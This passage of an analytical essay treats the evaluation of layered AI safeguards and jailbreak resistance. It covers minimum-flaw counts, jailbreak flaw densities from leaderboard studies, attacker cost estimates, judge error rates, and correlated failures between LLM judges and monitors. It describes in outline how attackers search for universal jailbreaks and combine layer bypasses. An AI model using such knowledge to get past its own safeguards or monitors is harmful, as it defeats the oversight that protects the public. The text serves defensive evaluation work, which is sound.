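The missing list matters most when an analyst has to decide whether two layers share a flaw. If the analyst gave each layer its own unknown flaw, as the network method does for different services, *k* would equal the number of layers. If the analyst pessimistically assumed that one flaw defeats all the layers, *k* would always be 1. Wang and colleagues warn about this second kind of answer, because assuming that every machine might have a malicious insider gives every network the lowest score, even after its security improves.

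One proposal for networks is to judge whether two services share a flaw by how similar their software is. Zhang and colleagues tried measuring similarity between versions of the Chrome browser. Versions from the same development branch shared more than 99.99% of their files, and versions from neighbouring branches shared about 88%. For AI layers, the closest equivalents to shared files are probably a shared base model and shared training examples. Similarity is only a clue, because two nearly identical programs can differ in the line that contains the flaw, and two classifiers with different designs can both lack training on the same subject.

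The 2010 paper also lets the analyst assign a probability to two exploits sharing a flaw, and report the expected value of *k*. Suppose testers have one bypass of a three-layer stack and think there is a 30% chance that it uses a single shared flaw and a 70% chance that it uses three separate ones. The expected number of flaws is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3, or 2.4. The testers should also report the 30%, because the average alone does not show the substantial chance that one flaw is enough.

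#### Flaws that work some of the time

The network method treats a software flaw as either present or absent, but a weakness in a classifier may work on only some requests in a class, because the classifier gives each request a score and blocks those above a cutoff. The model's answers can also vary when a user repeats a request. The tester therefore has to decide how often a weakness must work before it counts as a flaw, and *k* can depend on that decision.

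Suppose flaw S gets a request past all three layers 1% of the time. A tester who ignores flaws that work less than 5% of the time will leave S out and report a *k* of 2, while a tester with a 0.5% threshold will include S and report a *k* of 1. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding with S at least once, so a *k* of 1 is more accurate for that attacker. The threshold should depend on how many attempts an attacker can realistically make.

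Flaws in AI safeguards may also be harder to combine than flaws in a network. Attack graphs normally assume that attackers keep any access they gain, so an attacker who controls machine 1 still controls it while attacking machine 2. In a safeguard stack, one prompt often has to get past several layers at once, and rewording it to get past the input classifier may make the model refuse or misunderstand it. An attacker may therefore be unable to combine three flaws that each work alone, in which case route 1 in the example wouldn't exist.

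#### Routes that nobody listed

Leaving a route off the list has the opposite effect. Because *k* is a minimum, a missing route can make the computed value too high but never too low. In the example stack, an attacker needs only one flaw. Testers who calculated correctly but had never come across S would report a *k* of 2, or 3 if they had also missed D.

The same problem exists for networks. Stuxnet could spread on USB drives, which a map of network connections doesn't show. Wang and colleagues can represent this route by assuming that a user will mistakenly let the attacker in, but the analyst has to think of the route first. For an AI model, the missing route might be a second product that gives access to the same model without the output classifier. An attacker using that product would need only A and B, even if the developer had repaired both D and S.

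A developer can make such omissions less likely by listing every way users can reach the model and checking which layers apply to each. But nobody can list every flaw inside the layers, so a *k* found by testing should be reported as "at most" that number, along with how hard the testers looked for attacks that need fewer flaws.

Even for networks, there is little evidence that *k* predicts real attacks. The 2014 paper acknowledges that its authors had not tested the metric in the field, because that would take detailed data on both attacks and network configurations. Its case studies show that *k* can distinguish between designs that a scanner treats as equal, but not that attackers break into networks with a low *k* more often.

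### Easy flaws and hard flaws count the same

The measure *k* gives every flaw the same weight, so a stack with a higher *k* can be much easier to break. Suppose an attack on one stack needs only one flaw, but just one prompt in a million exploits it. An attack on another stack needs three separate flaws, one in each layer, but half of all prompts get past each layer. If the layers fail independently, one prompt in eight gets through all three.

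Wang and colleagues counted all unknown flaws equally because people generally thought nobody could measure how likely each one was. But they acknowledge that some comparisons are safe, since some operating systems have better security records than others, and they call weights or probabilities a natural extension of the method. They also suggest that if studies showed zero-day flaws to be more common, defenders could require a larger *k*.

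Zhang and colleagues later added probabilities. In one example, an attacker has an 8% chance of exploiting a service. If a second service on the route runs different software, the chance of exploiting both is 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%. If it runs the same software, the attacker can reuse the work and has a 90% chance the second time, so the overall chance is 7.2%, about eleven times higher. They derived the nominal 8% figure from a severity scale, not from records of attacks. They also warn that a wrong assumption about what attackers can do may weaken security.

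Equal weighting was reasonable when nobody knew anything about the flaws. It is harder to justify for AI safeguards, because a tester can run thousands of attacks and see how often each weakness lets one through. The objection to equal weighting matters less when the tester is comparing two versions of one stack. If the only change is a new layer that forces attackers to find an extra flaw on every route, the stack is harder to break, however easy that flaw is. The objection matters most when somebody uses *k* to compare stacks from different developers, whose flaws may differ greatly in difficulty.

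### Testing a defence against known exploit chains

Software companies can also test a defence without calculating *k*, by taking exploit chains that attackers have used and seeing whether anyone can make them work again. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, published in September 2025, describes such a test. The defence it introduced targets memory corruption, in which a bug lets an attacker read or change parts of a device's memory that should be off limits. The chip and operating system give blocks of memory secret tags and stop any program that tries to use a block with the wrong tag.

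Apple's attack team tried to break the design from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations, and finally on prototype hardware. The team tried to adapt exploit chains from real attacks to the new defence. Since future attackers would adapt too, it also chose newer bugs that seemed most likely to survive the defence and worked through every way of exploiting them.

Memory corruption bugs are usually interchangeable, so an attacker who loses one can often replace it with another. But Apple reports that the defence blocked so many steps that the team couldn't restore any of the chains by swapping in new bugs. A few kinds of bug survived, but Apple describes them as extremely rare and seldom useful for a complete attack.

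Swapping in new bugs makes this a much better test than replaying old attacks, because a patch for a single bug could stop an old attack. AI developers could do the same with the full bypasses they have recorded. After adding a layer, they would note where it stops each bypass and ask attackers to replace only the part that failed. If the attackers found replacements within hours, the layer would have blocked particular prompts without making the stack much harder to break.

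Apple was testing its own product, and failing to rebuild old chains doesn't rule out a new one. The security company Calif built an exploit that worked on a Mac with the defence switched on. Its researchers found the bugs on April 25, 2026 and had a working exploit by May 1, with help from Claude Mythos Preview at both stages. The attack starts from an ordinary user account, which is more access than a spyware operator usually begins with, and ends with full control. It uses two vulnerabilities, so *k* for that attack was at most 2.

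## Estimating how common the flaws are

Flaw density reflects how easily an attacker could find a flaw, which the chaining requirement leaves out. Testers can estimate flaw density without access to the system's internals by running a sample of attacks from a large pool. The estimate depends on which attacks are in the pool, how the testers choose among them, and what they count as success.

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, is a useful example because its technical report explains all three choices.

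### How the leaderboard samples attacks

Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 combinations from a pool of more than 100 million, all built from their 67 primitives. Each combination starts with one of 23 primitives that carry the harmful request, and the other 44 are optional additions. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the 23 starting primitives. One experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to test them) chose the other 500 with the same even spread, favouring additions that had worked before.

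The test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for specific technical information without giving a purpose, and half state the harmful aim openly.

Running every candidate on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. To save money, the team used a three-stage filter, applied separately to each combination of candidate, model and domain.

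| Stage | Requests per domain | Share on which the candidate must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 others | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

The first stage takes 60,000 attempts per model and rejects few effective attacks. A candidate that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing it, while one that works on 25% has about an 11% chance. A candidate that passes the third stage in any domain counts as a universal jailbreak.

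### From counts to densities

Dividing the number of universal jailbreaks by the number of candidates gives the flaw density for each model.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random candidates | Density | Found among 500 expert choices | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% | 385 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% | 231 | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

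The random sample is large enough to distinguish the two weaker models: the 95% confidence interval for the share of candidates that work is about 5% to 8% for Grok 4.5 and about 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the sample represents the pool, more than 6 million of the 100 million candidates would work on Grok 4.5, though a handful of flaws could account for all of them.

Grok 4.5 has a flaw density of 6.3% when candidates are drawn at random and 77% when the expert picks them, so the density depends on both the model and the search method. An attacker drawing at random would need about 16 candidates on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who chose as well as the expert would need one or two for either model.

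The gap between the models also depends on the search method. Grok 4.5's flaw density is 3.5 times Gemini's under random search but only 1.7 times under expert choice. A claim that one model is "three times easier to jailbreak" is therefore incomplete without an account of how the attacks were chosen.

The expert figures are harder to reproduce than the random ones because they depend on one person's experience. A less skilled red-teamer might have got 40% against Grok 4.5. The expert also didn't tailor the candidates to any particular model or domain, so tailored candidates could probably do better than 77%.

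#### A different pool

More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the security company Gray Swan reports how often jailbreak attempts succeed. The table gives the chance that a single attempt works on each of three models released in November 2026.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
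| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan counts single successes, while the leaderboard counts only attacks that work on most of a domain. A model can fail occasionally without having any universal jailbreak, so these figures don't show that OpenAI's safeguards have got worse since GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on the leaderboard.

Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions with cash prizes, where participants can adjust their prompts as they go. In the competition held from November 16 to 27, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to break to 11.4% for the easiest. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had a successful attack, which is further evidence that flaw density depends on who is searching.

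### What a zero result can rule out

No candidate produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but their flaw density could still be above zero. If the true density is *p*, the chance that 1,000 random candidates all fail is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the density. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/*n* after *n* trials with no success.

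In a pool of 100 million candidates, 0.3% is 300,000, so the random sample is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 working jailbreaks. More testing would lower this bound slowly. If 30,000 candidates were tested and all failed, the bound would be 0.01%, which still allows for 10,000 working jailbreaks.

The same shortcut applied to the expert's 500 failures would give 0.6%, but that number has no clear meaning because the expert's choices aren't a random sample of any pool. The failures are still good evidence, because the same choices worked 77% and 46% of the time on the other two models and would probably have exposed any common weaknesses of the same kind in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues also ran the first stage on these two models at a medium reasoning level, which makes the zeros slightly more impressive because models are generally easier to jailbreak when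 they reason less.

The study didn't cover attacks outside the pool, including adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query a model and change the prompt according to its replies. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can be particularly effective on the best-defended models, where fixed prompts tend to stop making progress. But each adaptive attack needs its own search against the live model, and running those searches for so many candidates and requests would have cost too much. The two strongest models therefore passed without being tested against the attacks most likely to work on them.

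Other testers have had more success. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested. *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026 by GAO, the US government's audit office, describes how covert testers used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. Neither result contradicts the leaderboard, because each group used its own search methods and criteria for success.

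#### The Minimal Standard

Timm and colleagues published a pass mark, the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, with the leaderboard. To meet version 1.0, a model needs reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed kinds reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only publicly described defences that several leading developers already use.

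Failing the standard is more informative than passing it. One universal jailbreak proves that a model has a weakness its competitors have dealt with, whereas a pass shows only that the cheap, fixed attacks in one pool rarely expose such weaknesses. FAR.AI acknowledges this limit in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

The standard sets no minimum number of candidates a tester must run before declaring a pass. A tester who ran 100 and found nothing could rule out only densities above about 3%. A test of that size would have about a 16% chance of finding no universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a density of 1.8%. Anyone who reports a pass should also report how many random candidates were tested.

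### Who judges the answers

Changing the judge can change a success rate more than changing the model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored the same attacks on open-weight models in several ways. For one type of attack, keyword matching gave an average success rate of 96.0%, while a language model following detailed scoring instructions gave 2.7%. Success rates also depend on the number of tries. When they sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request, the success rate was 50% even with the language-model judge.

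Simple checks for whether a jailbreak succeeded have become less reliable as models have changed. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave explains in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, that some models now respond helpfully but leave out the dangerous part. For example, a model asked how to make explosives might list licensed pyrotechnicians. A judge that checks only for a cooperative opening would count that response as a successful jailbreak.

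Timm and colleagues automatically scored each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how many items it contained from a list of harmful details. An answer had to pass all three to count as a jailbreak. They compared the automated verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. The automated judge wrongly flagged 8 of the 354 answers that weren't jailbreaks (2.3%) and missed 58 of the 246 that were (23.6%).

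Those are the error rates after reviewers rechecked the 84 answers on which the judge and the first human label disagreed. Before the review, the rates were 2.9% and 28.5%. The reviewers worked blind, but they didn't recheck the answers on which the judge and the human label agreed, so the review could only lower the error rates.

The false alarms hardly matter, because a candidate has to succeed on 54 of 72 requests (75%), and a 2.3% error rate won't produce that by accident. Missed jailbreaks matter a lot because they can make a strong attack fail. If the judge missed 23.6% of harmful answers at random, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76%, and one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail.

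The judge's misses probably make all the densities somewhat too low, most of all in biology, but they are probably not the main reason the study found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. The judge missed 33% of jailbreaks in biology, so even a perfect attack would score about 67% on average, too low to count as universal. It missed 27% in explosives, where a perfect attack would also score too low on average, yet both weaker models had universal jailbreaks there. The judge must therefore miss fewer answers from strong attacks than from weak ones. The expert's candidates also produced 10 universal jailbreaks in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3.

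The share of jailbreaks that the judge misses on the strongest models is unknown. The human-labelled sample included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but after review none of them was a real jailbreak, so they can't be used to measure how often the judge misses one. The sample had no answers from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The labellers were red-teamers, not chemists or biologists, and judged only whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess. The estimated flaw density could therefore include jailbreaks that produce confident but wrong answers. Gleave cites research in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but also newer work that found almost no loss in recent models. He advises against relying on reduced accuracy for safety.

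#### Attacks below the threshold

The 75% threshold leaves out every narrower attack, even though several narrow attacks may together cover most of a domain. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. It reports three figures for one attack run in 36 configurations on 100 harmful requests: the success rate of the best configuration, the average success rate over all 36, and the union coverage, which is the share of requests answered under at least one configuration.

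| Model | Best configuration | Average | Union coverage | Configurations at 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 100% | 2 of 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 43% | 0 of 36 |

By the leaderboard's rule, Llama-3.1-8B would have a density of zero, but an attacker who tried all 36 configurations would have got answers to 43 of the 100 requests. These are small open-weight models, and the gap may be different for a well-defended commercial one. Models that score zero on the leaderboard could still be somewhat vulnerable to an attacker who tries many configurations. The leaderboard's testers already have the first-stage results for every candidate, so they could report union coverage on those requests without further testing.

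Union coverage matters most for an attacker who needs one specific answer, while the number of universal jailbreaks matters more for one who expects to ask many questions over a long project and wants a method that keeps working. A tester who reports both doesn't have to guess which kind of attacker the system will face.

The choice of requests affects density too. Without any jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once in ten tries, and none of the 180 openly harmful ones. But according to The Cognitive Revolution, the openly harmful requests were barely harder to jailbreak than the technical ones.

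### What it costs to find one jailbreak

A density doesn't take account of how much each attempt costs, or how much testing an attacker needs before trusting a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost to jailbreak, which is what an attacker would spend on average before finding one universal jailbreak in a given domain:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor

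The price per attempt is what the model's provider charges to process the prompt and the answer. If the provider halved its prices, the cost to jailbreak would also halve, although the safeguards hadn't changed.

The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker tests. The formula assumes that the attacker screens each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on 95 more requests, for 103 in total. With 103 requests, the attacker has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an attack that works 75% of the time and an 80% chance of correctly accepting one that works 85% of the time. If one candidate in ten survives the screen, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 attempts per candidate, compared with 103 without the screen.

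The number of candidates per success is close to the inverse of the density, except that the formula weights each candidate by its estimated chance of passing both the screen and the longer test. An attack that works on 90% of requests has a weight of almost 1, and one that works on exactly 75% has a weight of a little over a third. If the weights of 1,000 candidates add up to 20, the attacker goes through 50 candidates per success.

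#### Correcting for near-duplicates

The redundancy factor accounts for successes that resemble one another. The formula first removes any primitives that every candidate contains. For each pair of candidates, it then calculates the overlap by dividing the number of primitives they share by the number that appear in either. If two jailbreaks each have three remaining primitives and share two of them, their overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

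The formula computes the effective number of distinct successes from these overlaps. For *n* equally strong successes with the same overlap *r* between every pair, this number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The redundancy factor is *n* divided by this number. The table shows the result for ten successes.

| Overlap between each pair | Effective number of distinct successes | Redundancy factor |
|---|---|---|
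| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

Timm and colleagues reason that ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten separate ideas do. They therefore count ten jailbreaks that share half their primitives as fewer than two, which raises the estimated cost more than fivefold.

That is true of the model's overall exposure, but it is a doubtful reason to raise the estimate of the attacker's effort. An attacker who draws candidates at random and stops at the first success needs the same number of tries on average whether the ten working candidates are similar or different. The correction makes more sense as a measure of how easily the developer could fix the flaws, since one repair may stop ten similar jailbreaks.

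The effective number isn't a count of flaws, either, because two jailbreaks with no primitive in common can exploit the same flaw.

#### Two kinds of dollar figure

The leaderboard's best-known figures, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are averages and don't come from this formula. The team divided its spending on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. The averages imply total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

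The formula gives higher figures, calculated separately for each domain. In domains where the study found universal jailbreaks, an attacker who screens candidates would spend an estimated $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without screening, the estimates are $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Mixing the two kinds of figure can reverse a conclusion. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain and describes cyber as the model's weakest domain. The formula gives $206, the highest cost among the four domains in which Grok 4.5 failed. The cyber jailbreaks may have been unusually similar to each other, or many may have only just reached 75%. Either would raise the formula's figure without changing the average.

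Wherever the study found no universal jailbreak, the report gives the cost of finding one as over $14,200. This figure is the average cost if the density is as high as the data allow under the rule of three, about one working candidate in 333. Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. But it is a lower bound only on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. At a density of one in 333, about a quarter of attackers would succeed within their first 100 candidates.

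All twelve combinations of model and domain with no successes have the same figure of $14,200, even when the attacker skips the screen. The formula should give different figures, because the models differ in price and screening saves money. The $14,200 appears to be a single ceiling applied everywhere, so it can't be used to compare Fable 5's defenses with GPT-5.6 Sol's, or either model's defenses in biology with its defenses in chemistry. The leaderboard's claim of a more than hundredfold spread compares an average of $58 with this ceiling.

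The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar estimates. When the team varied the number of screening requests from 0 to 30, the median estimate ranged from $122 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the estimate for Grok 4.5 was always lower. All the estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the work of building one.

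### Differences between domains, and what they say about *k*

Biology was the only domain in which Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no universal jailbreaks. Gleave gives two explanations in The Cognitive Revolution. Developers started with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year of work to become reliable. Dangerous biology is also easier to distinguish from harmless biology. In chemistry, the sensitive part is manufacturing, and most manufacturing knowledge has ordinary industrial uses.

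Outsiders can observe some of the difference. Timm and colleagues also sent the 360 requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the provider's system rejected them before the model generated anything. The table lists those rates (averaged over the technical and openly harmful requests) next to the estimated cost to a screening attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol has no cost column because its estimated cost is over $14,200 in every domain.

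| Domain | Grok 4.5: rejected early | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: rejected early | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | GPT-5.6 Sol: rejected early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | 82% | Over $14,200 | 99% | Over $14,200 | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 88% |

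The two weaker models held up in the one domain where their systems rejected most requests early. That suggests an input filter was doing much of the work there. But early rejection isn't necessary for a strong result. GPT-5.6 Sol's system rejected almost no plain chemical requests early, just like Gemini's, and still none of the 1,500 candidates became a universal jailbreak. Something later in its stack must have stopped them, or else its filter reacts to jailbreaks more than to plain requests. (Fable 5's system rejected every plain request early, in every domain.)

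The study tested whole systems from outside, so a cost of $307 or a density of 1.8% doesn't show how many flaws an attack needs. Gemini could be like the invented System B, with one shared flaw that 1.8% of random candidates happen to hit (*k* = 1), or like System A, with three independent layers that each let through about 26% of candidates (*k* = 3). The zeros for the two strongest models are just as ambiguous. Their safeguards may require an attacker to combine several flaws, or a single flaw may be enough but no candidate in the pool hits it.

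Google could distinguish between the two explanations for Gemini by running the same 1,000 candidates and recording each layer's decision separately, even after another layer had blocked the request. The same few candidates would get past every layer if the layers shared one flaw, whereas three independent layers would each let through about 260 candidates, mostly different ones.

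## Combining the two figures and testing whether layers fail independently

An evaluator can use a flaw density and a value of *k* to estimate how many tries a full bypass takes. The same density can imply a hundred tries or a million, depending on whether the layers fail independently.

### From density to effort

Suppose a stack has three layers and 1% of candidate attacks get past each one. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* tries on average. The table applies this rule to three cases, where *d* is the flaw density of a single layer (here 0.01).

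| Case | *k* | Formula | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers fail independently, and one candidate must pass all of them at once | 3 | 1/*d*^*k* | 1,000,000 |
| Layers fail independently, and the attacker can work on each one separately | 3 | *k*/*d* | 300 |
| One shared flaw defeats every layer | 1 | 1/*d* | 100 |

The reasoning is the same as for Systems A and B. In the first row, a candidate passes all three layers with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. In the second row, the attacker needs about 100 tries for each layer.

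The figure of 300 tries assumes that the attacker can tell which layer blocked a candidate, and that the three pieces still work when combined. The first assumption affects the estimate much more. An attacker who can't tell which layer blocked a candidate needs a million tries. If the attacker can tell, but only one combination in ten works, finding three pieces for each layer takes about 900 tries and gives 27 combinations to test, which will probably be enough.

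These are averages, and about one attacker in ten would get through the stack in the first row within 105,000 tries. The averages also assume that nobody bans the attacker before they succeed.

Many real stacks probably have some separate flaws and some shared ones. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, treats this case for two barriers. In symbols:

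chance that both fail = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂

Here *c* is the chance that a common cause defeats both barriers, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the chances that each fails independently when there is no common cause. When *q*₁ and *q*₂ are small, even a small *c* can account for most of the chance that both barriers fail.

Suppose a safeguard has three layers. One candidate in 10,000 hits a flaw that all three share, and the rest pass each layer independently 1% of the time. The chance of a full bypass is then 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000001, or about one in 9,900, compared with one in a million without the shared flaw. The shared flaw is a hundred times rarer than the ordinary flaws, yet it cuts the attacker's expected number of attempts by 99%. Testing each layer separately would hardly reveal it, because it raises each layer's miss rate only from 1% to 1.01%.

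### The chance that a chain exists

An attacker with a limited supply of candidates may never find a flaw in every layer. If a candidate works on a layer with probability *d*, all *n* candidates fail with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*, and at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*. For a full chain this has to happen in all *k* layers:

chance that a chain exists = (1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*)^*k*

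The table gives the result when one candidate in a thousand works on each layer (*d* = 0.001).

| Candidates per layer (*n*) | Average number that work on each layer | 1 layer | 3 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.0009 | 0.0000007 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |

Going from three layers to six makes a chain more than a thousand times less likely if the attacker searches 100 candidates per layer, but makes almost no difference if the attacker searches 10,000. Extra layers therefore protect a system only while flaws are scarce relative to the number of candidates the attacker can search. Once the attacker can expect to find several flaws in every layer, another layer does little more than add a fixed amount of work.

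Making flaws rarer helps the defender more than adding layers. An attacker needs about 1,580 candidates per layer to have an even chance of finding a chain through three layers. Doubling the number of layers to six raises that to about 2,210 per layer, while keeping three layers and making flaws ten times rarer raises it to about 15,800.

The formula applies to an attacker who can work on each layer separately. If one candidate has to pass all three layers at once, 30,000 tries (the same total as 10,000 per layer) give about a 0.003% chance of success, and each further independent layer makes that chance a thousand times smaller. An evaluator also can't use the leaderboard densities, such as 6.3% for Grok 4.5, as *d*, because the formula needs a density for each layer and those densities describe whole stacks.

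### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers tested the assumption of independent failure long before anyone applied it to AI safeguards. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. The slat and flap controls on the Airbus A310 used two versions and disconnected the system if they disagreed. The method adds reliability to the extent that the versions fail on different inputs.

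Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

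Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their separate failure rates would predict about 127 such inputs, roughly a tenth of the actual number. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes, and every shared mistake that Knight and Leveson analyzed occurred at both universities. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

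However, a shared mistake doesn't always lead to joint failure. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which was wrong at their programs' limited precision. As a result, each program failed between 71 and 206 times, but two or more failed on the same input only eight times. An evaluator who knows that two safeguards have a similar weakness therefore still has to measure how often they fail together.

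Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalize from one programming problem or conclude that N-version programming is useless. The layers of a safeguard stack might also fail more independently than the 27 programs did, because the layers do different jobs and the programs all did the same one. On the other hand, the experiment used random inputs, while an attacker would search for inputs that defeat several layers.

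### Why separate designs fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written separately could fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input is hard for everyone. For each input, let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ², so over all inputs:

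chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the separate failure rates leaves out the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes joint failures more common than multiplication predicts.

This effect could be very large for a safeguard stack. Suppose 2% of candidate attacks are hard to recognize, and each of three layers misses half of those but none of the others. Each layer then misses 1% of all candidates, as in the first example. But all three layers miss the same candidate 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25% of the time, so an attacker needs about 400 tries instead of a million. This happens even though the layers fail independently on any given hard candidate.

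Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same population of programmers. A developer can instead choose layers that work on different principles, so that requests hard for one layer are easy for another. The variance in the formula is then replaced by the covariance between the two layers' difficulties. This covariance can be zero or negative, and a negative value would make joint failures rarer than independence predicts.

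### Correlated errors between language models

Many safeguard layers are themselves language models, so correlated errors between models suggest that the layers may not fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. In another, with 349 models, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

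Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A developer who replaces two weak classifiers with two stronger ones may therefore get layers that are individually better but more alike in their errors.

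These figures don't show how often two safeguards would miss the same attack. Kim and colleagues measured whether models gave the same wrong answer when both failed, but the joint failure rate depends on how often both fail. Also, a classifier that only allows or blocks can miss an attack in only one way, so two that miss the same attack always give the same wrong answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) comes closer to measuring joint failure by reporting how often nine language models acting as judges made errors on the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel provided about as much information as 2.18 independent judges.

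Comparing models in pairs may not be enough either. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often 67 leading models all failed the same question. For open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, estimates of this rate based on pairwise correlations were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. An evaluator with a three-layer stack should therefore count the attacks that pass all three layers, as well as those that pass each pair.

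### What tests of safeguards have found

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
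|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two AI judges failed together almost five times as often as independence predicts, while the rules and the judge came close to the prediction. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

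Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two judges in the table were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules plus the judge were equivalent to about 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. Under a stricter count that treats sending an action to a human reviewer as a miss, one judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were together equivalent to only 1.26 independent layers.

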